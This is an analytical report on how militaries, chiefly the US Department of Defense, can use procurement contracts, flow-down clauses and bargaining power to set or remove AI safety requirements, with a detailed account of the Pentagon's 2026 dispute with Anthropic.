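# How Militaries Can Use Defence Contracts to Set AI Safety Requirements

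## What the defence industrial base is, and what counts as an AI safety requirement

Armed forces buy most of their equipment, and much of their software, from private companies. In the purchase contracts, a government can set conditions on how the supplier builds, tests and protects what it sells. These conditions bind only the companies that want the sale, while regulations bind everyone in a market, but a buyer can ask for more than the law requires. For example, no general law requires software firms to put their engineers through government background checks, but a firm that wants certain work from the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) must staff it with people who hold security clearances.

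The department now buys general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and its contracts increasingly set the rules for their military use. Lawyers call this "regulation by contract" and disagree about its merits. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes it as "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, is more hopeful. In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute, she urges governments to use their purchasing power now, while international rules are still missing, because contracts can specify technical details that general regulation cannot. But she concedes that only regulation can set durable, uniform standards.

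Part of her case is that buyers can reward companies for exceeding a minimum standard, which regulators mostly cannot do because regulation tends to be pass or fail. A buyer can reject any bid that misses a mandatory requirement, but it can also award points for qualities such as traceability or robustness, so that a company that spent money on them has a better chance of winning. The weakness is that a company can escape the requirement by giving up the sale, whereas a company that dislikes a statute has to obey it or leave the market.

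### The companies that supply a military

The defence industrial base consists of all the companies and other organisations that supply a country's military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) defines the American base broadly, including university laboratories, small businesses and multinationals, and suppliers of laptops as well as builders of aircraft carriers. On that definition, an AI company is part of the base if it sells the US defence department access to a model. Foreign firms belong to the base's global part, and US law groups research and production in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand with domestic research and production in a "National Technology and Industrial Base".

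The defence industrial base is layered, with prime contractors that sign contracts with the government and are responsible for the work, and subcontractors that sell to them or to other subcontractors. AI adds model developers, which train the models, and cloud hosts, whose data centres run them. Both can operate at different levels. A developer may sign with the department directly, or it may reach the military through a cloud host or a weapons maker that builds the model into its own product. A company's level matters legally because the government has no contract with subcontractors and depends on the prime contractor to pass requirements down to them.

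The department commits about half a trillion dollars a year to these contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts its unclassified commitments at $521 billion in fiscal year 2025, up 9.3 percent from the year before. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service that uses Treasury data, gives a lower figure of $491.6 billion, or 62 percent of all federal contract commitments that year. In the previous fiscal year, five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) received about 30 percent of the $445.1 billion total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

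The number of companies that share the rest depends on how far down the supply chain one counts, and figures for the lower layers are largely guesswork. In a rule on supplier cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2025), the department reported that an average of 32,756 firms a year won awards above the threshold for very small purchases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. To estimate how many firms the rule would affect, it subtracted 4,592 that it assumed sell only off-the-shelf goods, doubled the remainder on the assumption of two bidders per contract, and added five subcontractors for every bidder. The result, 337,968, includes losing bidders and makes no allowance for subcontractors that work for several bidders. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, cites a departmental estimate of over 200,000 suppliers and adds that the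 department's efforts to trace its supply chain give little insight into the vast majority of them.

This matters for any safety requirement that must apply throughout the supply chain, because the department cannot easily check a firm it does not know about. Asking suppliers for information may not solve the problem. The auditors recommended that the department test a contract term requiring suppliers to state where their goods come from. Some officials thought the information was readily available, but others expected the term to cost too much or suppliers to refuse.

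### How buying AI differs from buying weapons

The Pentagon is often the only customer for a missile, and sales abroad need federal permission, so the government is in practice the sole source of demand, which economists call a monopsony. A specialist company with one customer has little choice about that customer's terms. The White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026) describes the whole defence sector as a monopsony and shows how separate it has become from the rest of the economy. Companies that specialise in defence now receive 60 percent of the Pentagon's spending on major weapon systems, and commercial companies outside aerospace and defence receive 9 percent. Before the wave of mergers that began in 1993, firms with both civilian and military business received roughly two-thirds.

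The Pentagon is one of millions of customers for a general-purpose AI model, so the developer can survive losing a defence contract. By the time the military buys the model, the developer has also made most of the important decisions. It has chosen the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests, and written a usage policy for everyone. In a weapons programme, by contrast, the buyer specifies a product that does not yet exist. The concept for the F-35 fighter, for example, took shape in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011.

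American purchasing rules reinforce the difference. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rulebook. Part 12 covers goods already on sale to the public, which the government buys on commercial terms. The seller's standard terms are therefore the usual starting point, and the department has to add any special safety condition.

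AI also keeps changing after delivery. If a developer retrains a model or replaces it with a newer version, the test results from the day of purchase describe a product that the military no longer uses. Allenhöfer proposes writing repeated reviews into the supply contract and requiring the manufacturer to make any changes found necessary in a review.

It is also hard to tell which purchases include AI. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that AI is usually a component of something else, and that one weapon system may contain several AI components. A military may buy AI as part of a new vehicle or as an upgrade to an old one. A requirement that applies only when an official knowingly buys "an AI system" would miss much of this AI.

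### Four kinds of requirement

This report uses "AI safety requirement" to mean a contract condition meant to prevent harm from an AI system. The field has no settled classification of such conditions, but most of those under discussion fall into four kinds.

Security requirements protect the system and the data around it from theft and tampering. For example, a contract can require a supplier to hold a specified cybersecurity rating for its computers that store the department's sensitive information. The 2025 rule on supplier cybersecurity does this for defence suppliers whether or not they sell AI.

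Testing and documentation requirements make the supplier show that the system works. A contract might set a maximum error rate for software that recognises vehicles in aerial images, and require the supplier to hand over the test results. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish such expectations in advance, including error rates and testing protocols, so that companies can design for them. They also want militaries to keep the capacity to run their own tests, because otherwise the buyer has to rely on the supplier's claims.

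Human-control requirements state that a person must be able to direct or stop the system. For example, a contract might require that an operator be able to call off a drone's attack. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase is an instruction to the department, so before a supplier's engineers can act on it, someone has to specify which decisions the operator confirms, what the screen shows, and how long the system waits for an answer.

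Requirements on model behaviour or permitted use set out what the model will do when asked and what the customer may do with it. A contract might forbid the military from using a model to surveil people inside the country. These requirements are unusual because they can restrict the buyer, whereas security, testing and human-control terms mostly put work on the seller. A limit on permitted use often starts as the seller's own policy, which the military then accepts, narrows or rejects.

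These categories overlap. A model trained to refuse any order to fire that a human has not confirmed would meet both a requirement on behaviour and one on human control. The categories are still useful because some kinds of requirement are easier to check than others. An assessor can inspect a supplier's network before the contract begins. A developer will find it much harder to check whether a military keeps to a limit on how it uses a model, which may be running on a classified network.

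### The gap that contracts fill

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, excludes AI systems where, and in so far as, they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*(3)). Lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 24*: the EU treaties treat defence policy as a special case, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

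The Act exempts AI systems only where they are sold or used exclusively for military purposes. A targeting program sold only to armies is therefore outside the Act. If a company sells the same product to hospitals and armies, it must comply with the Act, although the army's own use of the product is exempt. An army's use of a civilian system is also exempt. If a police force takes over a military system for its own work, the Act applies. The exemption covers a separate version that a developer builds only for defence customers, but having a defence ministry as a customer does not free the developer from its civilian duties.

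International law overlaps with some AI safety requirements, but its duties fall on states. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons for legality. These rules do not specify how a manufacturer should meet them, so a state that wants a particular design feature still has to ask for it when it buys the weapon.

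The United States has no general statute on military AI. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, which the department can rewrite. Congress has legislated piecemeal, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Institute for Law & AI highlights the fiscal year 2026 act's framework for assessing AI models, its physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI purchases, and its policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

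Congress was considering further rules in June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next NDAA would write the "human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would have the department extend its directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A separate Senate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), proposed design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons, but it places its general duty on the Secretary of Defense, who would have to ensure that the military departments comply. Where a private company designs the weapon, the department would still need a contract to make the company comply.

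### Contracts can remove safeguards too

This arrangement does not guarantee that the buyer will ask for more safety. In March 2026, Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported on draft guidance from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, that would add "all lawful uses" language to its procurement guidelines. Such a term removes an existing limit by letting the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Limits of this kind were at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One can defend the term on the ground that elected governments, not their vendors, should decide what an army does.

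Safeguards can also be lost without any dispute over wording. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns of a widening gap between officials' authority to waive requirements and their capacity for oversight, as retirements and staff cuts shrink the purchasing workforce. Goussac and Boulanin see a similar danger wherever states rush purchases, because the steps that slow a purchase down are sometimes how states meet their legal obligations.

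A department can tighten or loosen all four kinds of requirement. It can insist on an outside security assessment or waive it, lengthen a test programme or shorten it, add a human confirmation step or have it removed, and accept a developer's limits on use or strike them out. It can do both in one contract, for example by demanding tighter protection against theft of a model while removing the limits on what its own staff may do with it. To judge how a military's requirements affect AI safety, one therefore needs to know which requirements it changed and whether it tightened or loosened them.

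## How a requirement becomes binding on suppliers and subcontractors

Most purchasing rules written by Congress and the Secretary of Defense apply to officials rather than suppliers. A supplier usually has to follow a requirement only after agreeing to a contract that contains it, and a subcontractor only after a firm further up the supply chain passes the requirement down. Several people handle the requirement along the way, and any of them can change, delay or omit it.

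### From policy to signed clause

The process starts with a statute or a policy decision. In Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress instructed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and then write it into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules and contract clauses. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the framework must cover tampering, security monitoring, and risks from staff and suppliers. A company that sells the Pentagon an AI model has no new duty under Section 1513 until the Pentagon amends the DFARS and a contracting officer puts the new text into that company's contract.

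Policy memos have the same limitation. The Pentagon's AI strategy of early 2026 rejected any limits on its use of AI beyond those in law, but it did not by itself change any developer's contract. The Pentagon planned to apply the policy through new "any lawful use" contract language, which it had not yet published when Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) appeared.

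Officials next have to turn the policy into a standard clause. The slow way is to publish a draft, collect comments and revise it, as the General Services Administration (GSA) has been doing with an AI clause for its own contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), in June 2026 the agency pulled back from its March draft's licence "for any lawful Government purpose" and added a requirement to give contractors a written warning and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

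The Pentagon also has a faster way, the class deviation, which is a memo signed by the head of its contracting policy office that replaces text in the rulebook for a whole category of purchases. Officials can also suspend requirements by memo. In July 2026 the department's chief information officer halted the move to the next phase of CMMC, its scheme for checking suppliers' cybersecurity. A revised class deviation from the Department of War (2026) lists that suspension as one of its reasons.

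A contracting officer, the official who can sign contracts for the government, then puts the clauses into the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. Some clauses are easier to drop at this point than others. Under the revised Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), published online as *FAR Overhaul*, an agency may waive a clause in a commercial purchase if the clause does not implement a statute or executive order, the contracting officer finds it inconsistent with customary commercial practice, and a senior official approves. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* lists the source of each clause that the Pentagon uses in commercial purchases. The clause on whistleblowers' rights implements a statute, so an agency cannot waive it this way. The document lists only the department's own cyber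 standards as the source of the CMMC clause.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI adoption, according to GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. An AI safety requirement based only on departmental policy is therefore much easier to remove than one enacted by Congress.

The supplier still has to agree. In the simplified procedure for commercial purchases of up to $9 million, the government's purchase order counts as an offer, which the supplier can accept in writing or by doing a substantial part of the work. A firm can therefore bind itself to the clauses without signing anything. The smallest purchases, which officials usually make with a charge card, need no written clauses. An office that buys a few chatbot subscriptions this way will probably get the vendor's ordinary terms, although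 the government's security bans still apply.

A new clause does not automatically apply to existing contracts. The White House budget office told agencies to add its "unbiased AI" terms to existing federal contracts where practicable, and to do so before using any option to extend them, according to McCarter & English (2026). Agencies have leverage at that point because a supplier that refuses may lose the extension.

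### Passing the clause down

The department applies requirements to subcontractors through flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put a clause into its subcontracts. Some clauses make each subcontractor do the same with its own suppliers.

By default, defence clauses do not extend to subcontracts for commercial products and services, which include most AI models and cloud hosting. The current rule took effect in February 2026 and appears in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*. A contractor "shall not include" the terms of a FAR or DFARS clause in a commercial subcontract, at any tier, unless an exception applies. For a DFARS clause, the clause itself must provide for commercial subcontracts. Otherwise, the requirement binds only the prime contractor, which would breach its own contract by passing the requirement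 down, even as a precaution.

The department's own documents number the subcontracting clause inconsistently. Its list of clauses for commercial purchases still uses 252.244-7000, but the Part 44 memo, which took effect on the same day, prescribes 252.244-7999. The discrepancy may be harmless, but a contracting officer has to notice it.

Congress tightened the limit in the 2026 act. According to Crowell & Moring, Section 1821 requires the department to list its defence-specific clauses for commercial purchases, and Section 1824 bars it from requiring contractors to include any clause outside that list in commercial subcontracts. A new AI clause would have to be added to the list before the department could require prime contractors to impose it on a cloud host that sells commercially.

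There is a reasonable case for these limits, because the department wants to buy from companies that do most of their business elsewhere, and such companies may stay away if every defence sale means renegotiating with their own suppliers. But the limits also leave the department with less information. In Washington Technology, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that commercial purchasing makes it difficult for the government to secure transparency, audit rights and data protections. The problem seems worse for AI than for most goods, because the developer knows most about a model's faults and may be two or three contracts away from the department.

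The department checks whether large contractors pass clauses down. If a contractor expects more than $50 million in government sales over the next 12 months, an official decides whether to review its purchasing system, partly to check that its subcontracts contain all the flow-down clauses that apply. A contractor with a serious weakness gets 30 days to respond to the first finding. If the final finding goes against it, it has another 45 days to fix the problem or submit a plan, and the department can withhold payments where the contract allows. However, the subcontracting clause that brings this review is missing from the standard lists for commercial purchases, so a company that sells to the government only on commercial terms would not normally face it.

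### Proof, payment and termination

A signed clause does little unless someone checks compliance. Under the CMMC clause, a company must hold a current cybersecurity status, confirm its compliance every year, and make sure its subcontractors comply before it hires them, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. In commercial purchases, agencies generally rely on the seller's own assurances. Part 12 directs agencies, as far as practicable, to let a seller use its existing quality system to test a product before delivery, and to rely on the seller for all testing of a commercial service. An agency that wants independent tests of a model has to make special arrangements for them.

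If a commercial supplier breaks a clause, the contracting officer must normally send a "cure notice", which gives the supplier a chance to fix the breach, before terminating the contract for cause. The supplier can appeal, and the termination goes into a federal database of contractors' records. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, without any breach, but it must then settle payment with the supplier. A contracting officer may well prefer to negotiate a correction, since termination takes away a product that the military is using.

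### Four ways of buying AI

How the department buys a model determines whose terms negotiations start from. In a negotiated purchase under FAR Part 15, the department drafts the solicitation and can bargain for incident reports, test results or a right to audit. Tillipman thinks this route leaves the most room for tailored terms, but it is slow and requires a lot of procedure, and she notes that agencies often avoid it for AI. The restriction on passing clauses to commercial subcontractors also still applies when the department negotiates with the prime contractor.

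In a commercial purchase under Part 12, the government starts from the seller's terms. Agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs, and they must take software under the licence offered to the public if it is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. The government has only the rights specified in that licence. Agencies should generally not require a software seller to hand over technical information that it does not customarily give the public, which could well include a detailed incident report on a model.

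The department can add standard clauses that its own rulebook prescribes for commercial purchases. Any other clause must match customary commercial practice or receive a formal deviation. Under Part 12, agencies must judge offers by how well they meet the government's requirement. The department can therefore also describe incident reporting as part of the service it wants to buy and prefer sellers that offer it, though this works only if at least one seller is willing to do so.

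Once any part of the department has bought an item as commercial, later buyers must generally do the same unless the head of the contracting office determines in writing that the commercial procedure was wrong or is no longer appropriate.

Neither side's standard terms apply automatically to an other transaction, a type of agreement that is exempt from the FAR. The department used other transactions in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The parties can agree on broad rights for the military, strict limits on use, or both, but a requirement that nobody raises will be missing from the agreement. Requirements also won't flow down to subcontractors unless the negotiators write that in.

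The military can also get a model through a reseller or a cloud host. Tillipman points out that many agencies receive AI as an upgrade to office software they already license, on the terms of the existing agreement. An agency would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms. Other agencies order through GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, the Schedule, which Part 12 directs them to use before running their own competition. They are bound by the terms GSA accepted and have little authority to change them.

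GSA's proposed clause could affect Pentagon orders from the Schedule. As first drafted, the clause would have overridden the seller's commercial licence on AI matters, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

### An incident-report clause, contract by contract

Suppose the department hires a company to build a tool that reads aircraft maintenance records and flags parts for replacement. The company uses a language model through a cloud host, which licenses the model from its developer. The department wants a report within three days whenever the model invents a maintenance record, leaks data to another customer or shows signs of tampering.

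The department and the prime contractor negotiate the first contract under Part 15, and the prime contractor accepts the reporting duty. The contractor can report invented records that its own staff or the mechanics notice, but it needs the host's help with leaks and tampering because it cannot see what happens on the host's servers.

The second contract is a commercial subcontract between the prime contractor and the host. If the department used a DFARS clause, the prime contractor must include it in the subcontract if the clause provides for commercial subcontracts, and must otherwise leave it out. If the department wrote a one-off term instead, the prime contractor could negotiate with the host for similar reports, because the wording of the ban covers only FAR and DFARS clauses. If the clause does provide for commercial subcontracts and the host accepts it, the department will hear about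 break-ins at the data centre.

The third contract is between the host and the developer, which licenses its model only on standard commercial terms. Those terms include no promise to report incidents, so the reporting clause does not bind the developer. If the developer learned from an airline that its latest model produces false records when it reads very long files, it would have no contractual duty to tell the host, and the department would not get the report that its own contract requires.

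If the host had been the firm that sells only on standard terms, the clause would have stopped one contract earlier and never reached the developer, even if the developer had been willing to agree to it.

The prime contractor is now in breach if it promised to report every incident, which it cannot do without the developer's cooperation. If it promised to report only the incidents it knows about, it is still in compliance, but the department learns nothing. The prime contractor could switch to another model, or the department could make its own agreement with the developer. Failing that, the department can pay for regular tests of the finished tool, which may catch the invented records but will probably miss a leak or a theft at the developer.

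GSA has tried to address this problem in its drafting. Its March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines a "Service Provider" that is not a party to the government's contract. Contractors would have to pass the June version down to developers, operators and integrators throughout the model's supply chain, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Wording of this kind would settle whether the prime contractor may pass the clause down, but it would not make a developer sign. If the developer refused, a contractor that needs a compliant model would have to find another supplier.

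### How much of a company a condition covers

A condition can reach every firm in the supply chain and still affect only a small part of each firm's work. The incident-report clause covers only the delivered maintenance tool and the model inside it. The developer could sell the same model to an airline without having to report incidents.

Other conditions cover the systems that a company uses to do the work, whether or not it hands them over. GSA's March draft applied both to AI that a contractor provides to the government and to AI that it uses in performing the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act similarly bans contractors from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek "with respect to the performance of a contract with" the department. An engineer could not use DeepSeek to write code for a Pentagon project, but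 could still use it on a civilian one. The ban is harder to follow if both projects share code.

The broadest conditions apply to the whole company, so a supplier can lose its eligibility over something unconnected with the product it sells. Section 889 Part B of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Chinese telecoms equipment, even if only in offices that do no government work. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* also bars it from contracting with firms that use the lobbyists of listed Chinese military companies.

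President Trump used this scope to influence how defence companies spend their money. In Executive Order 14372, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), he declared that large contractors may not pay dividends or buy back their own shares, "effective immediately", until they deliver better products on time and on budget. However, the enforcement provisions apply only to contractors that the Secretary has first identified as underperforming, investing too little or producing too slowly while paying out money to shareholders. Each gets a notice and, where the law permits, 15 days to submit a remediation plan approved by its board. If that fails, the Secretary can use existing contract remedies or the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industrial production.

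The President ordered a new term for future contracts, including renewals. It would prohibit buybacks and dividends during a period of underperformance and require executives' bonuses to depend on deliveries and production instead of short-term financial measures. He gave the Secretary 60 days to take steps towards adding the term. Even a presidential order on company finances thus relies largely on contract clauses.

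The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next NDAA. From mid-2027, the department could sign contracts only with companies that agree in writing not to buy back shares or pay dividends, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The ban would apply even to small businesses and companies that perform well, unless the Secretary approved a company's plan to invest in defence production. At the end of July 2026, the full Senate had not taken up the bill.

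The same analysis raises doubts about how far the department can make contracts depend on a company's general conduct and suggests that a statute would not settle all of them. Similar doubts could arise if a developer's eligibility depended on how it tests and protects all its models, including those it never sells to the military.

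## How much bargaining power the military has over AI developers

A developer can turn down a contract, so the military's power to set AI safety requirements depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing and how easily the military could do without the developer's model.

### The supplier's choice

A simplified inequality illustrates the choice. A company accepts a requirement if:

**P + B > C**

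P is the yearly profit from defence sales, or revenue minus the cost of providing the service. B is the indirect benefit of staying on good terms with the military, such as keeping customers that are defence contractors. C is the yearly cost of complying, which includes engineering work, outside assessments, and the profit lost if customers or staff leave because the company complied.

An imaginary developer earns $30 billion a year in commercial revenue and $100 million in defence revenue, and keeps 30 percent of each as profit. P, its profit from defence work, is then $30 million. If the military asks for a security assessment that costs $10 million, the developer accepts even if B, its other losses from refusing, is zero. If the military instead asks it to drop a limit on surveillance, and the developer expects to lose 0.5 percent of its commercial revenue in protest, then C, the cost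 of complying, is $45 million and it refuses. But if it also expects that refusing would cause a public quarrel with the government and drive away 1 percent of its commercial revenue, B is $90 million and it accepts. In this example, small changes in how commercial customers react affect the decision more than the whole defence contract does.

A hypothetical weapons maker of the same size, with $30 billion in yearly revenue, might get 60 percent of that revenue from the Pentagon and make a 10 percent profit on it. If refusing the Pentagon's terms meant losing all that work, the company would lose $1.8 billion in yearly profit, so it would accept very demanding terms to keep the work.

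Real companies can only guess at B and C, and some executives will refuse certain work at almost any price. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it had already made a sacrifice comparable to losing its Pentagon contract.

### How much revenue is at stake

The five largest contractors received an average of about $27 billion each from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2024, according to Congressional Research Service figures. Specialists such as Lockheed Martin get most of their revenue from the Pentagon.

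The developers' contracts are far smaller. Anthropic describes its own as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling on what the department can spend, so actual payments may have been much lower. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the contract's share of it depends heavily on the date chosen. In the table below, the February 2026 figure comes from Particle News, a news aggregator, and the others from the company's share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

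| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Whole ceiling spent in one year | Ceiling spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 52% | 26% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Annual rate, February 2026 | about $14 billion | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |

When Anthropic signed its defence contract in July 2025, the contract's ceiling was more than half of the company's revenue for the previous year. In the first half of 2026, the company took in revenue equal to that ceiling roughly every two days. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company's prospectus puts all government agency contracts at under 1 percent of annual revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5 percent each.

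Other developers may be more exposed to military pressure. SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, xAI, said in its share filing that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business. A threat to its rocket contracts could therefore influence which terms it accepts for its AI.

### What a refusal can cost elsewhere

Revenue shares leave out B, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed could be large. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company's products from defence contracts. President Trump also ordered other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

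Defence contractors buy AI for their own work, so the Pentagon can pressure a developer through its customers. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the threatened designation a "secondary boycott" and noted that eight of the ten biggest US companies reportedly used Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

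The formal letter was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it barred contractors only from using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*). Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft kept selling Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

Some customers were alarmed anyway. Anthropic's lawyer said at a court hearing in March that at least 100 of them, from drug companies to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel contracts, Axios reported. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed as "rumors" the claim that the government had urged private companies to avoid Anthropic. Both accounts could be true,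 since cautious customers could postpone contracts without any urging from the government.

Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Al Jazeera and Reuters, stresses that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded the sum. Anthropic also had a legal interest in showing serious harm. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, so any losses did not stop its growth, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

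Other government departments can add to the pressure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The Pentagon does not control export policy, but a developer considering a refusal may worry about what other departments could do.

Accepting military work can also harm a developer indirectly. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced a backlash after it made a deal with the Pentagon following Anthropic's refusal, and that hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified work. A developer that depends on a few sought-after researchers has to take such objections seriously.

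### How much the military depends on a developer

Anthropic had some leverage because Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network. Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute. Vincent (2026) also reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by then.

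Replacing Claude took longer than planned. Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude, according to Fortune (2026). It did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October, more than a month after the deadline.

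Accounts conflict over when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael said that work on Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, says in the same article that the delay shows such models are "not just plug and play".

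In November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article. His answer seems narrower than the October statement and leaves open whether some use continued.

Meanwhile, on 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with seven other companies for its classified networks, as Noury reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026). A deal with Oracle brought the total to eight. Three of the eight (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle) are mainly cloud hosts. The other five (Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection) develop models that could in principle replace Claude.

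In practice, the military had fewer options at first. Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), and a Pentagon official said some of the eight companies did not yet have formal contracts. By September, Maven's users had both ChatGPT and Grok. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model.

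Switching suppliers helps the military only if the new developer accepts the disputed term. Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". This was partly right, because the Pentagon found other suppliers, but at least one of the May agreements called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Michael himself described guardrails as "negotiable".

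OpenAI's negotiations suggest that a supplier can also get a term removed. A contract document released under freedom-of-information law asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely refuse military requests. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon took it out. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told The Intercept the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon dropped the wording before the two sides signed on 6 February 2026, while it was still negotiating with Anthropic.

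### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The inequality holds only if a supplier is free to refuse. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, might take that freedom away. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting on 24 February 2026 threatened to use the Act against Anthropic and to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei had until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

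Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) distinguishes between the powers the Act gives the government. The government regularly uses the Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. An AI developer would then have to serve the military first, with the same product everyone else gets. The Act also lets the President require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

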